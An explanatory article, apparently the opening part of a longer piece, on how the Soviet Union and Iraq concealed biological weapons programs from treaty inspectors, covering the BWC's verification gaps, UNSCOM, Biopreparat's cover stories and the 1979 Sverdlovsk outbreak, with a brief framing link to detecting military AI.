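# How the Soviet Union and Iraq hid biological weapons programs from inspectors, and what this implies for detecting military AI

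## What was banned, and why are biological weapons easy to hide?

Biological weapons use disease-causing microbes, or toxins (poisons made by living things), to harm people, animals or crops. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling them. The Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons program while it was a party to the treaty. Iraq built a smaller program in the 1980s and, after losing the 1991 Gulf War, told United Nations inspectors for four years that it had never made such weapons. Both governments hid much of the work in places that looked civilian. The two cases also bear on detecting military AI, since software and trained models may leave fewer physical traces than a biological weapons plant.

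### A ban that turns on purpose

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of biological weapons, so states could still lawfully make and store them, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. Article I of the BWC goes further. The text in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* commits each party never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, which include preventing disease and protecting people against it. It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

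Article I does not name specific microbes. In a legal commentary, Tuzmukhamedov (2021) calls the article's test a "type/quantity/purpose" criterion, and purpose matters most. A flask of anthrax bacteria is legal in a laboratory that tests cattle vaccines, but the same flask breaks the treaty if its owner means to use it to start a production run for bombs. The loose wording is justified because medicine needs dangerous microbes and any fixed list would soon go out of date. But inspectors can test a flask's contents far more easily than they can determine what its owner intends to do with them.

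A few grams of a pathogen suit a laboratory and many tonnes suit a war, but the political scientist Marie Chevrier argues that a wide range of quantities in between fits both. Within that range, she writes, "a judgment of the intent of the possessor is inescapable" (quoted in the notes to Smithson's *Germ Gambits*, a history of the inspections in Iraq). The allowance for protective work makes intent harder to judge, because an army that wants to defend its soldiers against anthrax has to study anthrax. Iraq used this excuse in August 1991, when it told the first biological inspection team that its military research had been defensive.

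### What the negotiators left out

Britain put forward the first draft of a separate treaty on biological weapons on 10 July 1969. That November, the United States unilaterally renounced its biological weapons. The Soviet Union at first insisted that the treaty also cover chemical weapons, but in March 1971 it dropped this demand and agreed on a common text with the United States. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), this text left out two key provisions of the British draft, on-site verification and a ban on research.

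The draft treaty, which CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019) reproduces in full, banned research only if it was "aimed at production" of banned agents. The final treaty's ban starts at development, and its text doesn't define where research ends and development begins.

The term "on-site verification" somewhat overstates the other provision, because the British draft contained no routine inspections. A state that believed it was under biological attack could complain to the UN Secretary-General, who would investigate without delay. A state that only suspected another of running a secret factory had to go to the Security Council, and the Secretary-General would investigate only if the Council asked. When Joseph Godber, a British minister, explained the changes to Parliament in Hansard (1971), the main losses he listed were an express ban on use and the complaints procedure for cases of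 use. The Soviet Union held a veto in the Security Council, so the British draft probably would not have opened any Soviet laboratories to inspectors either. It would, however, have set a precedent for on-site investigations by the UN.

The treaty that came into force offers two remedies. Article V obliges the parties to consult one another about problems, and Article VI lets a party lodge a complaint with the Security Council. *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament* (Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky, 1991) points out that any permanent member of the Council can veto an investigation. For everything else, governments had to rely on their own intelligence services. Other arms treaties of the period had better means of verification. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States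 and the Soviet Union monitored their agreements on strategic missiles with satellites and radar.

Neither superpower pressed for stronger verification. The United States had already decided that giving up germ weapons served its interests whatever other countries did, and it expected negotiations over inspection to be slow and difficult. The Soviet Union generally preferred national means of verification to international ones. According to Meselson and colleagues, Sweden and others asked for stronger measures but failed to get them. When the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty 110 to 0, France abstained, in part because it thought the international controls were inadequate. Later attempts to add a verification system have also failed.

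### Iraq and the terms of a cease-fire

The Soviet Union was a party to the BWC from the day it took effect and was one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's official documents. According to Smithson, Iraq signed on 11 May 1972 but became a party only on 19 June 1991, so it built its whole program after signing the treaty but before ratifying it. The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* still counts the program as a violation of Iraq's commitments as a signatory. But Article VI covers only complaints by one party against another, so it did not apply to Iraq while the program was being built.

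Military defeat changed this. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early in 1991. The UN Security Council's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991), adopted on 3 April, set the terms of the formal cease-fire. Besides inviting Iraq to ratify the BWC, it made four demands that concern biological weapons:

- Within fifteen days Iraq had to declare the locations, amounts and types of all its biological weapons, agents and related facilities.
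- It had to accept urgent inspection on the spot, both at the sites it declared and at any others the inspectors chose.
- It had to give up all these items for destruction, removal or "rendering harmless".
- It had to promise never to acquire such weapons again and to submit to long-term monitoring of that promise.

The same resolution created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to carry out the inspections. It also kept the embargo on Iraqi exports, mainly oil, in place until the Council agreed that Iraq had complied.

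According to the United Nations, an exchange of letters in May 1991 spelled out UNSCOM's rights to move anywhere in Iraq without notice, enter any site above or below ground, copy any record, interview people, photograph from the air, and take samples out of the country for analysis. By the end of 1998, UNSCOM had sent more than 250 inspection missions.

No arms-control treaty gives inspectors as much power as UNSCOM had, because states write treaties for themselves and do not volunteer for such intrusive inspections. Iraq accepted them after losing the Gulf War. Smithson quotes Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy chairman, who later wrote that UNSCOM was what Iraq got "instead of an invasion and occupation in 1991." Sanctions, and at times military force, backed the inspections. According to the United Nations chronology, France, Britain and the United States bombed sites in southern Iraq in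 January 1993 after Iraq barred UNSCOM's aircraft, and Iraq then let the flights resume. Two former chief inspectors told Smithson they thought such frequent surprise inspections, backed by military action, were very unlikely under an ordinary treaty.

A November 2002 resolution gave UNSCOM's successor, the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), still wider powers. Inspectors could freeze activity at a site and question Iraqis abroad with no official in the room (USINFO, 2002).

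### One set of equipment, two uses

Even with all these rights, UNSCOM did not get Iraq to admit that it had run an offensive program until July 1995. Much of the difficulty came from the equipment, because almost everything in a biological weapons plant is dual-use, meaning that it serves both peaceful and military purposes.

The central machine is the fermenter, a closed vessel that keeps microbes fed and at the right temperature while they multiply. Makers of antibiotics and vaccines depend on it. *Iraqi CBW Armament and the UN Special Commission* (1991), from an arms-control bulletin, reports that Iraq bought a 150-litre fermenter in 1985 and installed it the next year at Salman Pak, a research site near Baghdad. A fermenter of that size would be ordinary in any industrial laboratory.

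Growth media, the nutrients on which microbes live, are just as ordinary. Hospitals use small amounts to identify the germ infecting a patient, and industry uses large amounts. Inspectors cannot tell from the powder itself what it is for, but they have reason for suspicion when a country buys far more than its hospitals and factories could use. Such purchases later helped expose Al Hakam, Iraq's main production plant.

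A vaccine plant makes the best cover because production of many vaccines starts with the dangerous microbe. The staff know how to grow it safely in bulk and have a legitimate reason to keep it. At Daura, near Baghdad, Iraq had a factory for vaccine against foot-and-mouth disease, which affects cattle. UNSCOM eventually identified equipment there that Iraq had used to produce biological weapons, according to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*.

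Inspectors therefore had to treat a good part of a country's medical system as suspect. UNSCOM's second biological inspection, which ended on 3 October 1991, covered ten sites, including a pharmaceutical plant, a blood bank and several vaccine facilities, according to CBW Events' *October 2016 selections* (2016).

### What a satellite can see

Intelligence analysts look for signatures, which are observable traces of a hidden activity, such as a building, a purchase or a power load. A missile silo has a very strong signature because it is a large fixed structure with no civilian use, and a satellite can photograph it. The American-Soviet missile agreements of the 1970s relied on satellite photography, and both sides promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Missiles are also easy to count. By April 1995, UNSCOM had accounted for all 819 Scud-type missiles that Iraq had imported,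 according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995).

Plants that enrich uranium for bombs are harder to spot, though still conspicuous. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 study for the US Congress, found that producing nuclear material gives the best chance of detecting a secret nuclear program. The processes can require large buildings, a great deal of electricity and specialised machinery. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also bars most of its members from running a plant that handles nuclear material outside international safeguards, so finding one probably means a violation, whereas finding a secret fermenter hall is much weaker evidence.

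Biological weapons programs also cost far less than nuclear ones, so a government can hide the spending in a health or farming budget. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the cheapest way to openly make one nuclear bomb a year would cost about $200 million, while the plant for a large biological arsenal would cost perhaps less than $10 million. Iraq spent many billions of dollars on its nuclear program. *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz, 2003) cites an American military intelligence estimate of $100–200 million for its biological program.

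A big germ plant leaves some traces. X-201, an American plant in Arkansas, made bacterial weapons before 1969. According to Meselson and colleagues, it and the plant that filled its munitions together needed two million gallons of water a day, five megawatts of electricity and an initial staff of 858. These are the needs of a sizeable factory and don't indicate weapons in particular. By 1993 biotechnology had also allowed small facilities to produce on a large scale.

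Nuclear programs can also be hidden. Western intelligence missed a large part of Iraq's before the Gulf War, including the electromagnetic equipment Iraq was using to try to enrich uranium. A biological weapons program, meanwhile, becomes easier to recognise once it reaches bombs, sprayers and test ranges, which have few innocent explanations. The Soviet Union tested its biological weapons on an island in the Aral Sea. At Salman Pak, inspectors heard of a chamber for testing airborne germs, and Iraqi officials showed them its crushed remains on a rubbish dump outside Baghdad.

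### How inspectors work around the problem

A single object rarely proves whether a state has a weapons program, so inspectors compare what the government tells them with what they can check. They start from the declaration, the state's own account of its sites, materials and past work. They use a material balance to compare what the state acquired with what it can show it used, destroyed or still holds. Managed access lets them into a sensitive site under agreed limits that protect commercial or military secrets, as UNSCOM and Iraq arranged for some sites in June 1996. The UN's 1995 report on monitoring in Iraq warned that no element of the monitoring system would give confidence by itself.

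Leitenberg supplies most of the Soviet dates that follow, and the UN chronology most of the Iraqi ones.

| Date | Soviet Union and Russia | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Moscow opposes Britain's draft of a separate ban | |
| 1971 | Moscow accepts a separate treaty; late in the year its leaders approve a huge expansion of the weapons program | |
| 1972 | Signs the BWC (April) | Signs the BWC (May) but does not ratify |
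| 1973–74 | Sets up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation for weapons work | |
| 1975 | The BWC comes into force; the program now violates it | |
| 1979 | Anthrax breaks out in the city of Sverdlovsk | |
| 1986 | | Weapons-related work begins at Salman Pak, by Iraq's later account |
| 1988 | | Construction of Al Hakam begins |
| 1989 | The director of a weapons institute defects to Britain (October) | |
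| 1990 | Britain and the United States privately ask Moscow to end the program (March) | Invades Kuwait (August) |
| 1991 | The Soviet Union dissolves (December) | Resolution 687; Iraq denies having a biological program (April), joins the BWC (June) and receives the first biological inspection (August) |
| 1992 | President Yeltsin admits the program; Russia agrees to visits with Britain and the United States (September) | Admits only a "defensive" program (May) |
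| 1993–96 | The three-way talks stall and end | |
| 1995 | | Admits an offensive program (July) and, after General Hussein Kamel leaves for Jordan, filled weapons (August) |
| 1996 | | UNSCOM supervises the destruction of Al Hakam |
| 1998 | | UNSCOM withdraws (December) |
| 1999 | | UNMOVIC replaces UNSCOM (December) |
| 2002 | | The Security Council demands a new declaration within 30 days (November) |
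| 2003 | | American-led forces invade (March) |

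## How did the Soviet Union build a banned program and keep it secret?

The Soviet Union began work on biological weapons in 1928, but by the late 1960s the program had stalled. Most senior officers believed that nuclear weapons had made biological ones unnecessary. The microbiologist Igor Domaradsky, who later held a high post in Biopreparat, recalled that the military command considered closing the program. Soviet biology was too weak to revive it. Until 1964 the country's leaders had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reconstructs how the program grew into the world's largest. The official papers are still secret, so Zilinskas relies on memoirs and on interviews with former weapons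 scientists, none of whom had a clearance high enough to follow top-level decisions.

### A weapon as a way to pay for biology

Yuri Ovchinnikov probably did more than anyone else to revive the program. He was a gifted chemist who became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties. Soon afterwards he became one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. He had probably heard from his contacts in the West that biologists there were learning to cut DNA and move genes between organisms. Soviet laboratories were already behind, and catching up would be expensive.

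In 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov sent a memorandum to the party's Central Committee. He reportedly modelled it on a physicist's 1938 memorandum to Stalin, which had proposed a large nuclear weapons program in secret cities. Ovchinnikov argued that the new biology could solve scientific problems in germ warfare, that this was vital to national defence, and that the state would have to commit large resources for a long time. This summary comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, the institute director who defected in 1989. He had not read the memorandum, but knew its contents from friends in the Academy. Lecture slides by Leitenberg date the memorandum to 1971 and list three other scientists alongside Ovchinnikov. The slides are online at CISSM, Leitenberg's research centre at the University of Maryland.

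The scientists seem to have cared more about the money than about the weapons. Several of Ovchinnikov's former colleagues told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that he had no personal interest in germ warfare and saw it as a route to political power and to funds he could hand out. He is often quoted as saying that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon, though he may never have said it. The slides from CISSM call the motive "parochial", a competition for resources in molecular genetics. The American geneticist Joshua Lederberg met Ovchinnikov in 1985 and noted his claim to have won Brezhnev's personal backing to modernise Soviet biology for the sake of medicine and agriculture. The note is good evidence that Ovchinnikov had influence with Brezhnev, but it is poor evidence of what he told Brezhnev, because he would hardly have mentioned weapons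 to an American.

A top-secret edict followed in 1971, giving high priority to military biotechnology and ordering the creation of Biopreparat. A second edict, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. Together they gave Ovchinnikov's colleagues their new science and the weapons institutes a respectable reason to exist.

### Why the generals agreed

Brezhnev disliked military questions and left them largely to the Ministry of Defence. Zilinskas infers that the General Staff, the ministry's planning body, made the real decision. General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor, had run the germ weapons program there since the 1950s. He needed to defend the program against officers who called it useless, and Ovchinnikov's science gave him an argument.

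The wider situation helped him. The General Staff thought the United States was ahead in strategic weapons, and Soviet troops had fought Chinese troops on the border in 1969. Soviet planners also tended to copy any new American technology. A germ that no adversary knew about or had prepared a defence against might give the Soviet Union an advantage after a nuclear exchange or offset China's numbers. A secret weapon cannot deter anyone, but once Moscow had signed the BWC it could not have advertised the weapons anyway.

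According to CISSM's slides, the Ministry of Defence was unenthusiastic about the new program and partly carried on with its older methods. The delivery systems were also weak: Leitenberg found only spray tanks for medium bombers and air-dropped bomblets, neither of which could reach the continental United States apart from Alaska. He concludes that Europe and China must have been the targets, but nobody outside the Russian government knows what the military planned to do with the weapons. The ambitions of the scientists and of Smirnov's office therefore explain more of the decision than military demand does.

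The date of the decision to expand the program is uncertain. Leitenberg puts the Central Committee's approval at the very end of 1971, while Zilinskas dates the decision only to between 1969 and 1971. Either way, Soviet leaders made it before they signed the treaty in April 1972.

### Disbelief in the American renunciation

President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in November 1969 should have weakened the case for a Soviet program. The United States destroyed its stocks in front of American and foreign journalists, and in August 1972 it let the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, tour former weapons laboratories that were soon to become cancer research institutes. Conversion had hardly begun, so the visitors saw a building much as the army had left it, and Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. The dual-use problem thus also affected a government that was telling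 the truth, since it could not prove that weapons work had stopped by showing an empty laboratory.

The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the United States was still developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Every former scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed on the point had sat through such briefings, and some found them crude. The usual story was that the Americans had closed their military laboratories and moved the work to universities and companies. This was false, but the American program had used both as contractors before 1969. The US Army later told Congress that the program had placed 288 contracts with 73 educational institutions and 440 with 181 industrial firms in that period.

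Zilinskas thinks the heads of the KGB and of the GRU, the military intelligence service, had enough raw intelligence to know that the United States had no hidden biological weapons program. They may not have passed this down, and the GRU often exaggerated American strength to help generals get funding. If so, many planners sincerely believed in an American program because better-informed officials found it useful to let them.

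### What the American disinformation did

The United States had encouraged this belief. From about 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research, to mislead Soviet defence scientists. The effort grew out of a chemical weapons operation codenamed Shocker. After November 1969 the handlers began using a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological program. The FBI had not cleared this with the rest of the government. According to CISSM, the National Security Council learned of the operation in 1971, when the FBI briefed a group of State Department officials and one of them alerted the council. The government shut the operation down by the middle of that year. It is unclear whether anyone sent the Soviet side a closing message.

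Leitenberg calls the operation incomprehensibly foolish, but does not think it drove the Soviet decision. He gives several reasons:

- The Central Committee papers he has seen, dating from 1986 to 1992, never refer to it.
- It does not appear in any version of the 1971 memorandum or of the decision that followed.
- None of his informants had heard of it. He had interviewed former Politburo staff, Foreign Ministry officials and senior managers of the weapons program.
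- Soviet intelligence never managed to find a place in the United States where such a program might be running.

The first of these is weak, since papers from 1986 may well not mention what someone believed in 1970. The operation also ran during the months when Soviet leaders were deciding. In their 2012 history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas were more open to the possibility that the campaign had an effect. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), summarises their view as being that the campaign "may have reinforced" a belief that Soviet officials already had. That weaker claim seems about right, because Ovchinnikov wanted funds and Smirnov wanted to keep his program, and neither reason depended on a double agent.

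### Who did the work

In 1973 the General Staff replaced Smirnov's old office with the 15th Directorate, which he ran until 1985. The directorate controlled the military institutes and directed civilian bodies that nominally answered to other ministries. The Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated all Soviet arms production, monitored the work and set its five-year plans. The main project for weapons against people was codenamed Ferment, and the one for weapons against crops and livestock was codenamed Ekology.

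Biopreparat was the largest civilian part of the program. FAS's *Biological Weapons* dates its start to 1973, while other accounts give April 1974, when the state administration for the microbiological industry issued the order that created it. The gap may reflect the time between a secret decision and the formal order, since the party and the Defence Ministry had issued their decrees on the 15th Directorate in 1973.

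The table below combines the list of institutions in CISSM's slides with staff figures from *Bioweapons from Russia*, a 1999 article in Issues in Science and Technology by the arms-control specialist Jonathan Tucker.

| Body | Role | Main sites | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence, 15th Directorate | Overall direction; military research, production and testing | Institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk; test site on an island in the Aral Sea | About 15,000 |
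| Biopreparat | Research, development and standby production behind a civilian front | Obolensk, Koltsovo (the virus institute Vector), Leningrad, Lyubuchany, Stepnogorsk | About 40,000, of whom 9,000 were scientists and engineers |
| Ministry of Agriculture | Weapons against crops and livestock | Institutes at Vladimir, Pokrov, Golitsino, Otar and Tashkent | About 10,000 |
| Ministry of Health | Mainly defence, with some help to the weapons work | The anti-plague institutes, a network that guarded the country against dangerous diseases | No separate figure |
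| Academy of Sciences | Supporting research | Four main institutes | Hundreds |

Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus the island. Tucker counts 47 non-military facilities and five military ones. These totals are close, but any total depends on how many of Biopreparat's ordinary factories it includes.

The Soviet Union brought its health ministry directly into offensive work. Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, knows of no other country that used its civilian health agency this way. Anti-plague scientists collected microbes in the field for ordinary public health reasons, and had orders to report especially dangerous strains to Biopreparat and the military.

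Estimates of the program's total staff range from 25,000 to 70,000, largely because they count different things. The lowest, 25,000 to 32,000, comes from FAS and covers 20 to 30 laboratories and research institutions, which probably leaves out many of the factories. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director until he left for the United States in 1992, told Congress that more than 60,000 people had worked on research, development and production across all the ministries. His testimony, *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* (Alibek, 1998), put Biopreparat's share at about 32,000 people in 40 facilities. Tucker's total of about 70,000 also comes from Alibek, so the two highest estimates rest on one witness who gave different numbers at different times. The GAO, which audits for the US Congress, reported in *Biological Weapons* (2000) that as many as 15,000 scientists and researchers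 remained at the former institutes, not counting support staff or anyone who had already left.

These numbers include guards, cleaners and technicians, and in Biopreparat's case people who made real medicines, so they don't measure how many people knowingly made weapons.

### Names, addresses and guards

Soviet officials concealed the program partly through the names they used. It appeared in Politburo papers as "Special Problems". Its institutes had post office box numbers instead of street names, and the 15th Directorate was Post Office Box A-1968. This attracted little attention because many secret Soviet institutes of all kinds had such addresses. An outsider could tell from a box number that a site was secret, but not what it did.

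Biopreparat's headquarters was a mansion in Moscow, on a side street so narrow that passersby could miss it. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) describes how army officers worked there in civilian clothes and posed as ordinary scientists. Alibek, a colonel, carried two versions of the internal passport required of every Soviet citizen. One gave his military rank, and the other listed him as a civilian employee. The staff once talked for days about a car with American diplomatic plates that had parked across the street for a few moments.

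Each institute had two KGB departments, called the First and the Second. According to CISSM, they handled security and all communications and kept the documents, including the books of "recipes", or written procedures for each weapon agent. The KGB therefore kept scientists' own results and handled their letters and calls to the outside.

### Two cover stories, one inside the other

A "legend" was the Soviet term for a prepared cover story that gave a site or project a false purpose. Biopreparat's institutes had two.

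The open legend, told to local people and most outsiders, was that the institute did civilian work. According to the slides from CISSM, about 15% of the work really was civilian, and it was done to support the cover. Visitors could see real products, and the staff could publish real papers. The legend was also plausible because the country already had a large industry that grew microbes to make medicines and food supplements. Zilinskas lists this ready-made cover among the six factors behind the decision to expand the program. FAS says the staff was split about evenly between new weapons and "cures and antidotes", a much higher share of harmless-sounding work. The two figures need not conflict, since developing a vaccine for one's own troops is not civilian work.

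Some people would see too much to believe this story. A regional official, for example, might wonder why a drug institute needed so many guards. The closed legend, meant for such people, was that the institute did secret work on defence against biological attack. This was a better cover story than the first because the Soviet Union did have a defence program. That program was codenamed Problem 5, after the fifth in a series of health ministry commissions on dangerous diseases. Its work, which ranged from detecting foreign germs to finding treatments, was also top secret. Each pathogen had a code number, and institute directors sometimes spent hours turning coded orders into instructions their scientists could follow.

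The closed legend explained the guards, the dangerous microbes and the refusal to answer questions, and it described work that the BWC allows. Anyone who saw through the first story would find a second that was secret and partly true, and would have little reason to suspect a third. Zilinskas found that Biopreparat's weapons scientists knew about Problem 5 and used it as cover, while the people who worked on Problem 5 knew nothing of Ferment, except possibly some institute directors.

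Alibek's testimony describes how the planners built a cover story for their work on smallpox. The World Health Organization had limited stocks of the virus to two laboratories, one of them a Moscow institute that had no part in the weapons program. In the late 1980s Biopreparat set out to have the Soviet stock moved to Vector, which was already secretly working on smallpox as a weapon. An official collection would explain why the virus was there. Studying the virus's genes was also easy to justify, because scientists everywhere wanted a record before the last stocks were destroyed. The planners intended to explain the genetic engineering as vaccine research, though Alibek doubted that foreign experts would believe this.

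### Did the workers know?

Only staff at the third level of awareness, who held an F clearance, knew that the program's purpose was to attack. At Vector, about 30 of the 4,200 staff had this clearance, or less than 1%.

Secrecy was also tight at the top. Zilinskas writes that the program was classified above nuclear weapons because the treaty was about to make it illegal. He points to a large American interview project from 1990–93, in which former Soviet planners talked at length about nuclear, chemical and conventional war, but the words "biology" and "biological" do not appear in its two volumes.

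Most of the workforce may have been innocent. In his 2006 article, Zilinskas says that most of the scientists, engineers and technicians did not know the ultimate purpose of their work. Biopreparat scientists have also said that nobody told them about the BWC. That is possible, because *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that the treaty had come into force but did not print Article I, which contains the ban, or Article II, which requires states to destroy their stocks.

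Domaradsky did not believe that staff were ignorant of the work's purpose. He said the milk "would not yet be dry on lips" of anyone who failed to understand it, meaning that only a child could have missed it. He was well placed to judge, since he had directed two anti-plague institutes before he joined Biopreparat and headed its research council. But someone that senior may overestimate what a junior technician could work out.

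The KGB briefings support him. Officers told scientists that the enemy was making germ weapons and that their country must do the same, which more or less told them what they were making. Scientists at the military institutes even heard about the treaty, and were told that the Americans were breaking it. The claim of ignorance is much stronger for the anti-plague system, where most of the scientists Zilinskas's team interviewed had never heard even of Problem 5.

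The clearance figures count the people the state had formally told, and many more must have guessed. Some of those who knew found ways not to dwell on it. *Return to Obolensk*, a book chapter about a meeting with Domaradsky, reports that he insisted he and a colleague thought of themselves as creating "strains, not weapons". The guessing hardly threatened the secret, because someone with no documents, no clearance and no safe way to speak is not much use to a foreign intelligence service.

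### Factories in place of stockpiles

A weapons stockpile can expose a government that has promised not to have one, because it needs bunkers, guards and special handling, and a bomb full of anthrax has no plausible civilian purpose. The Soviet Union reduced this risk with mobilisation capacity, meaning factories that made civilian goods in peacetime but could switch to weapons on order. The first such plants dated from the late 1950s, before the treaty.

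Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight of these plants, and Tucker's list includes Omutninsk, Berdsk, Penza, Kurgan, Pokrov and Stepnogorsk. Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, had fermenters of 20,000 litres, more than a hundred times the size of the one Iraq installed at Salman Pak. But satellite images could show only an industrial plant with industrial equipment. The incriminating evidence was the plan to convert the plant, which was kept on paper and known to a few managers. According to Alibek, the program tested all of these facilities after 1972 to check that they were ready.

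Estimates of how much agent the Soviet plants could have produced vary widely. Leitenberg says that the standby plants together could have begun making thousands of tons within a year of an order. Alibek puts the capacity of all facilities at "many hundreds of tons" a year. According to Tucker's article, the complex could make 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week by 1987, or about ten tonnes a year. The estimates may differ partly because some count wet material and others dried, or because some cover one plant and others cover all of them. The gap also shows how hard it is to estimate potential production, even for people who have talked to the program's managers.

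The Soviet Union kept some stocks in addition to its mobilisation capacity. Alibek testified that it stored hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons each of smallpox and plague. He also said the Sverdlovsk plant was producing scores of tons of anthrax a year when the 1979 accident happened there. After the accident, the military moved this production to Stepnogorsk, where Biopreparat's civilian front would hide it.

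### False declarations

The Soviet government also had to lie in writing. When it ratified the BWC in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons and therefore nothing to report. In the later 1980s, the parties began to exchange yearly reports meant to build confidence in the treaty. The Soviet government used its reports to repeat the closed legend to foreign governments. According to CISSM's slides, it admitted only to a defensive program throughout Gorbachev's years in power.

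After President Yeltsin had admitted the program, the US arms control agency still judged Russia's report for 1992 "incomplete and misleading in certain areas", according to Alibek, who quotes the agency. It found nothing new in the reports for the next four years.

These statements were easy to make because no inspector could check them, but they were hard to withdraw. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry circulated a draft resolution to fifteen people. It proposed telling the West that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was under investigation and exchanging some information with the United States. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected within days, partly because an exchange would contradict every earlier Soviet claim never to have had such weapons. The deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, backed down the next day and blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two Central Committee staff members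 added that Karpov had no right to disclose anything about the subject.

This quarrel is on record because one of those two, Vitaly Katayev, kept papers that later went to an archive at Stanford University. Hoffman (2010) published translations of some of them in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*.

### Lies inside the government

Katayev's papers also show that officials deceived one another. On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest about the program. (Leitenberg's testimony dates the protest to March, but his slides and the Soviet papers date it to May.) The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a letter he had requested explaining the program. Hoffman calls the letter a very selective account. CISSM judged that it contained real facts, some disinformation, and the familiar claim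 that the Americans were doing the same thing.

How much Gorbachev knew before then is in dispute. Hoffman considers his role up to that date unclear. Leitenberg says the Politburo documents prove "with absolute certainty" that he knew of an illegal program while he was denying it to Western leaders. Earlier events support Leitenberg's view, since the Politburo was discussing the subject in 1986, and Zilinskas reports that Gorbachev approved a secret decree in 1987 to scale the program back. But Gorbachev may have known that the program existed without knowing everything it contained. The slides name him as one of four people who "know everything", along with Zaikov, Yazov and the head of the KGB, yet he depended on the other three for his facts, and at least one of them was not being fully truthful.

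Soviet diplomats had to deliver the denials. Biopreparat and the Military-Industrial Commission drafted a reply to the Western protest, and when Alibek brought it to the Foreign Ministry, Karpov told him that he knew "none of what is written here is true". The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, nevertheless told his American counterpart on 1 August that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. He alluded to the episode in his memoirs, writing that lying is always unproductive.

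Deception of this kind is useful because a diplomat or president who knows little about a program can deny it convincingly. It also weakens political control, because a leader who wanted to end the program would have to rely on reports from the people who wanted to keep it.

### Getting ready for inspectors

The Soviet leadership began to worry about inspectors well before any defector talked. In the mid-1980s it was negotiating a chemical weapons treaty that, unlike the BWC, would include visits to suspect sites. Inspectors looking for nerve gas might come across a biological weapons plant. By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing what to do about this risk.

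The plan was to destroy the stocks of biological weapons and remove the lines that filled the munitions within eighteen months, and to keep the rest. According to CISSM, the Ministry of Defence and Biopreparat then repeatedly asked for extensions, into 1990. Leitenberg believes that the destruction of stocks did not start until late 1989. Some dismantling came earlier. A Russian general later said that the Sverdlovsk factory was destroyed in 1986–89, which Alibek explains as a response to Western pressure and the prospect of inspections. The two accounts are consistent if the military first dismantled a plant it no longer relied on and kept its weapons for as long as it could.

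Destroying the munitions and filling lines made sense as concealment, since they would have revealed the program. The dual-use fermenters, freezers full of microbes and genetics laboratories could stay. The program could also replace the destroyed stocks, because the standby plants could make new agent on order.

After the 1987 decree, the health ministry soon gave up its offensive work and Biopreparat's institutes had less money, but advanced research never stopped. The old stocks had contained only natural or conventionally bred strains. By 1990, scientists had tested the genetically altered strains and had them ready. Production was due to continue until mid-1991, several months after the first American and British teams arrived.

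## What did Western governments know before the defectors?

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site called Compound 19 in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and drifted south on the wind. At least 66 people died. Until the first defector arrived ten years later, this accident was the strongest evidence Western governments had that the Soviet Union was breaking the BWC. They could not prove it, and through much of the 1980s some leading American scientists found the Soviet explanation believable.

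### The outbreak and the story about meat

The first victims in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of 1.2 million people, fell ill on 4 April 1979, and laboratory tests identified anthrax about a week later. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes the city's response. Ambulances took suspected cases to Hospital No. 40. Fire brigades washed buildings and trees in the worst-hit district, police shot stray dogs, and clinics vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. Those who died had been ill for three days on average. The KGB later confiscated the hospital records.

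Officials blamed infected meat, and posters warned people not to buy meat that no vet had inspected. The story was easy to believe because anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals, people can catch it by handling or eating infected animals, and it had been present in the region since before the 1917 revolution. Like the legends of the secret institutes, the story was also partly true. Sheep and cattle south of the city were dying of anthrax because the same cloud had reached them.

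### Rumours, and a second look at the photographs

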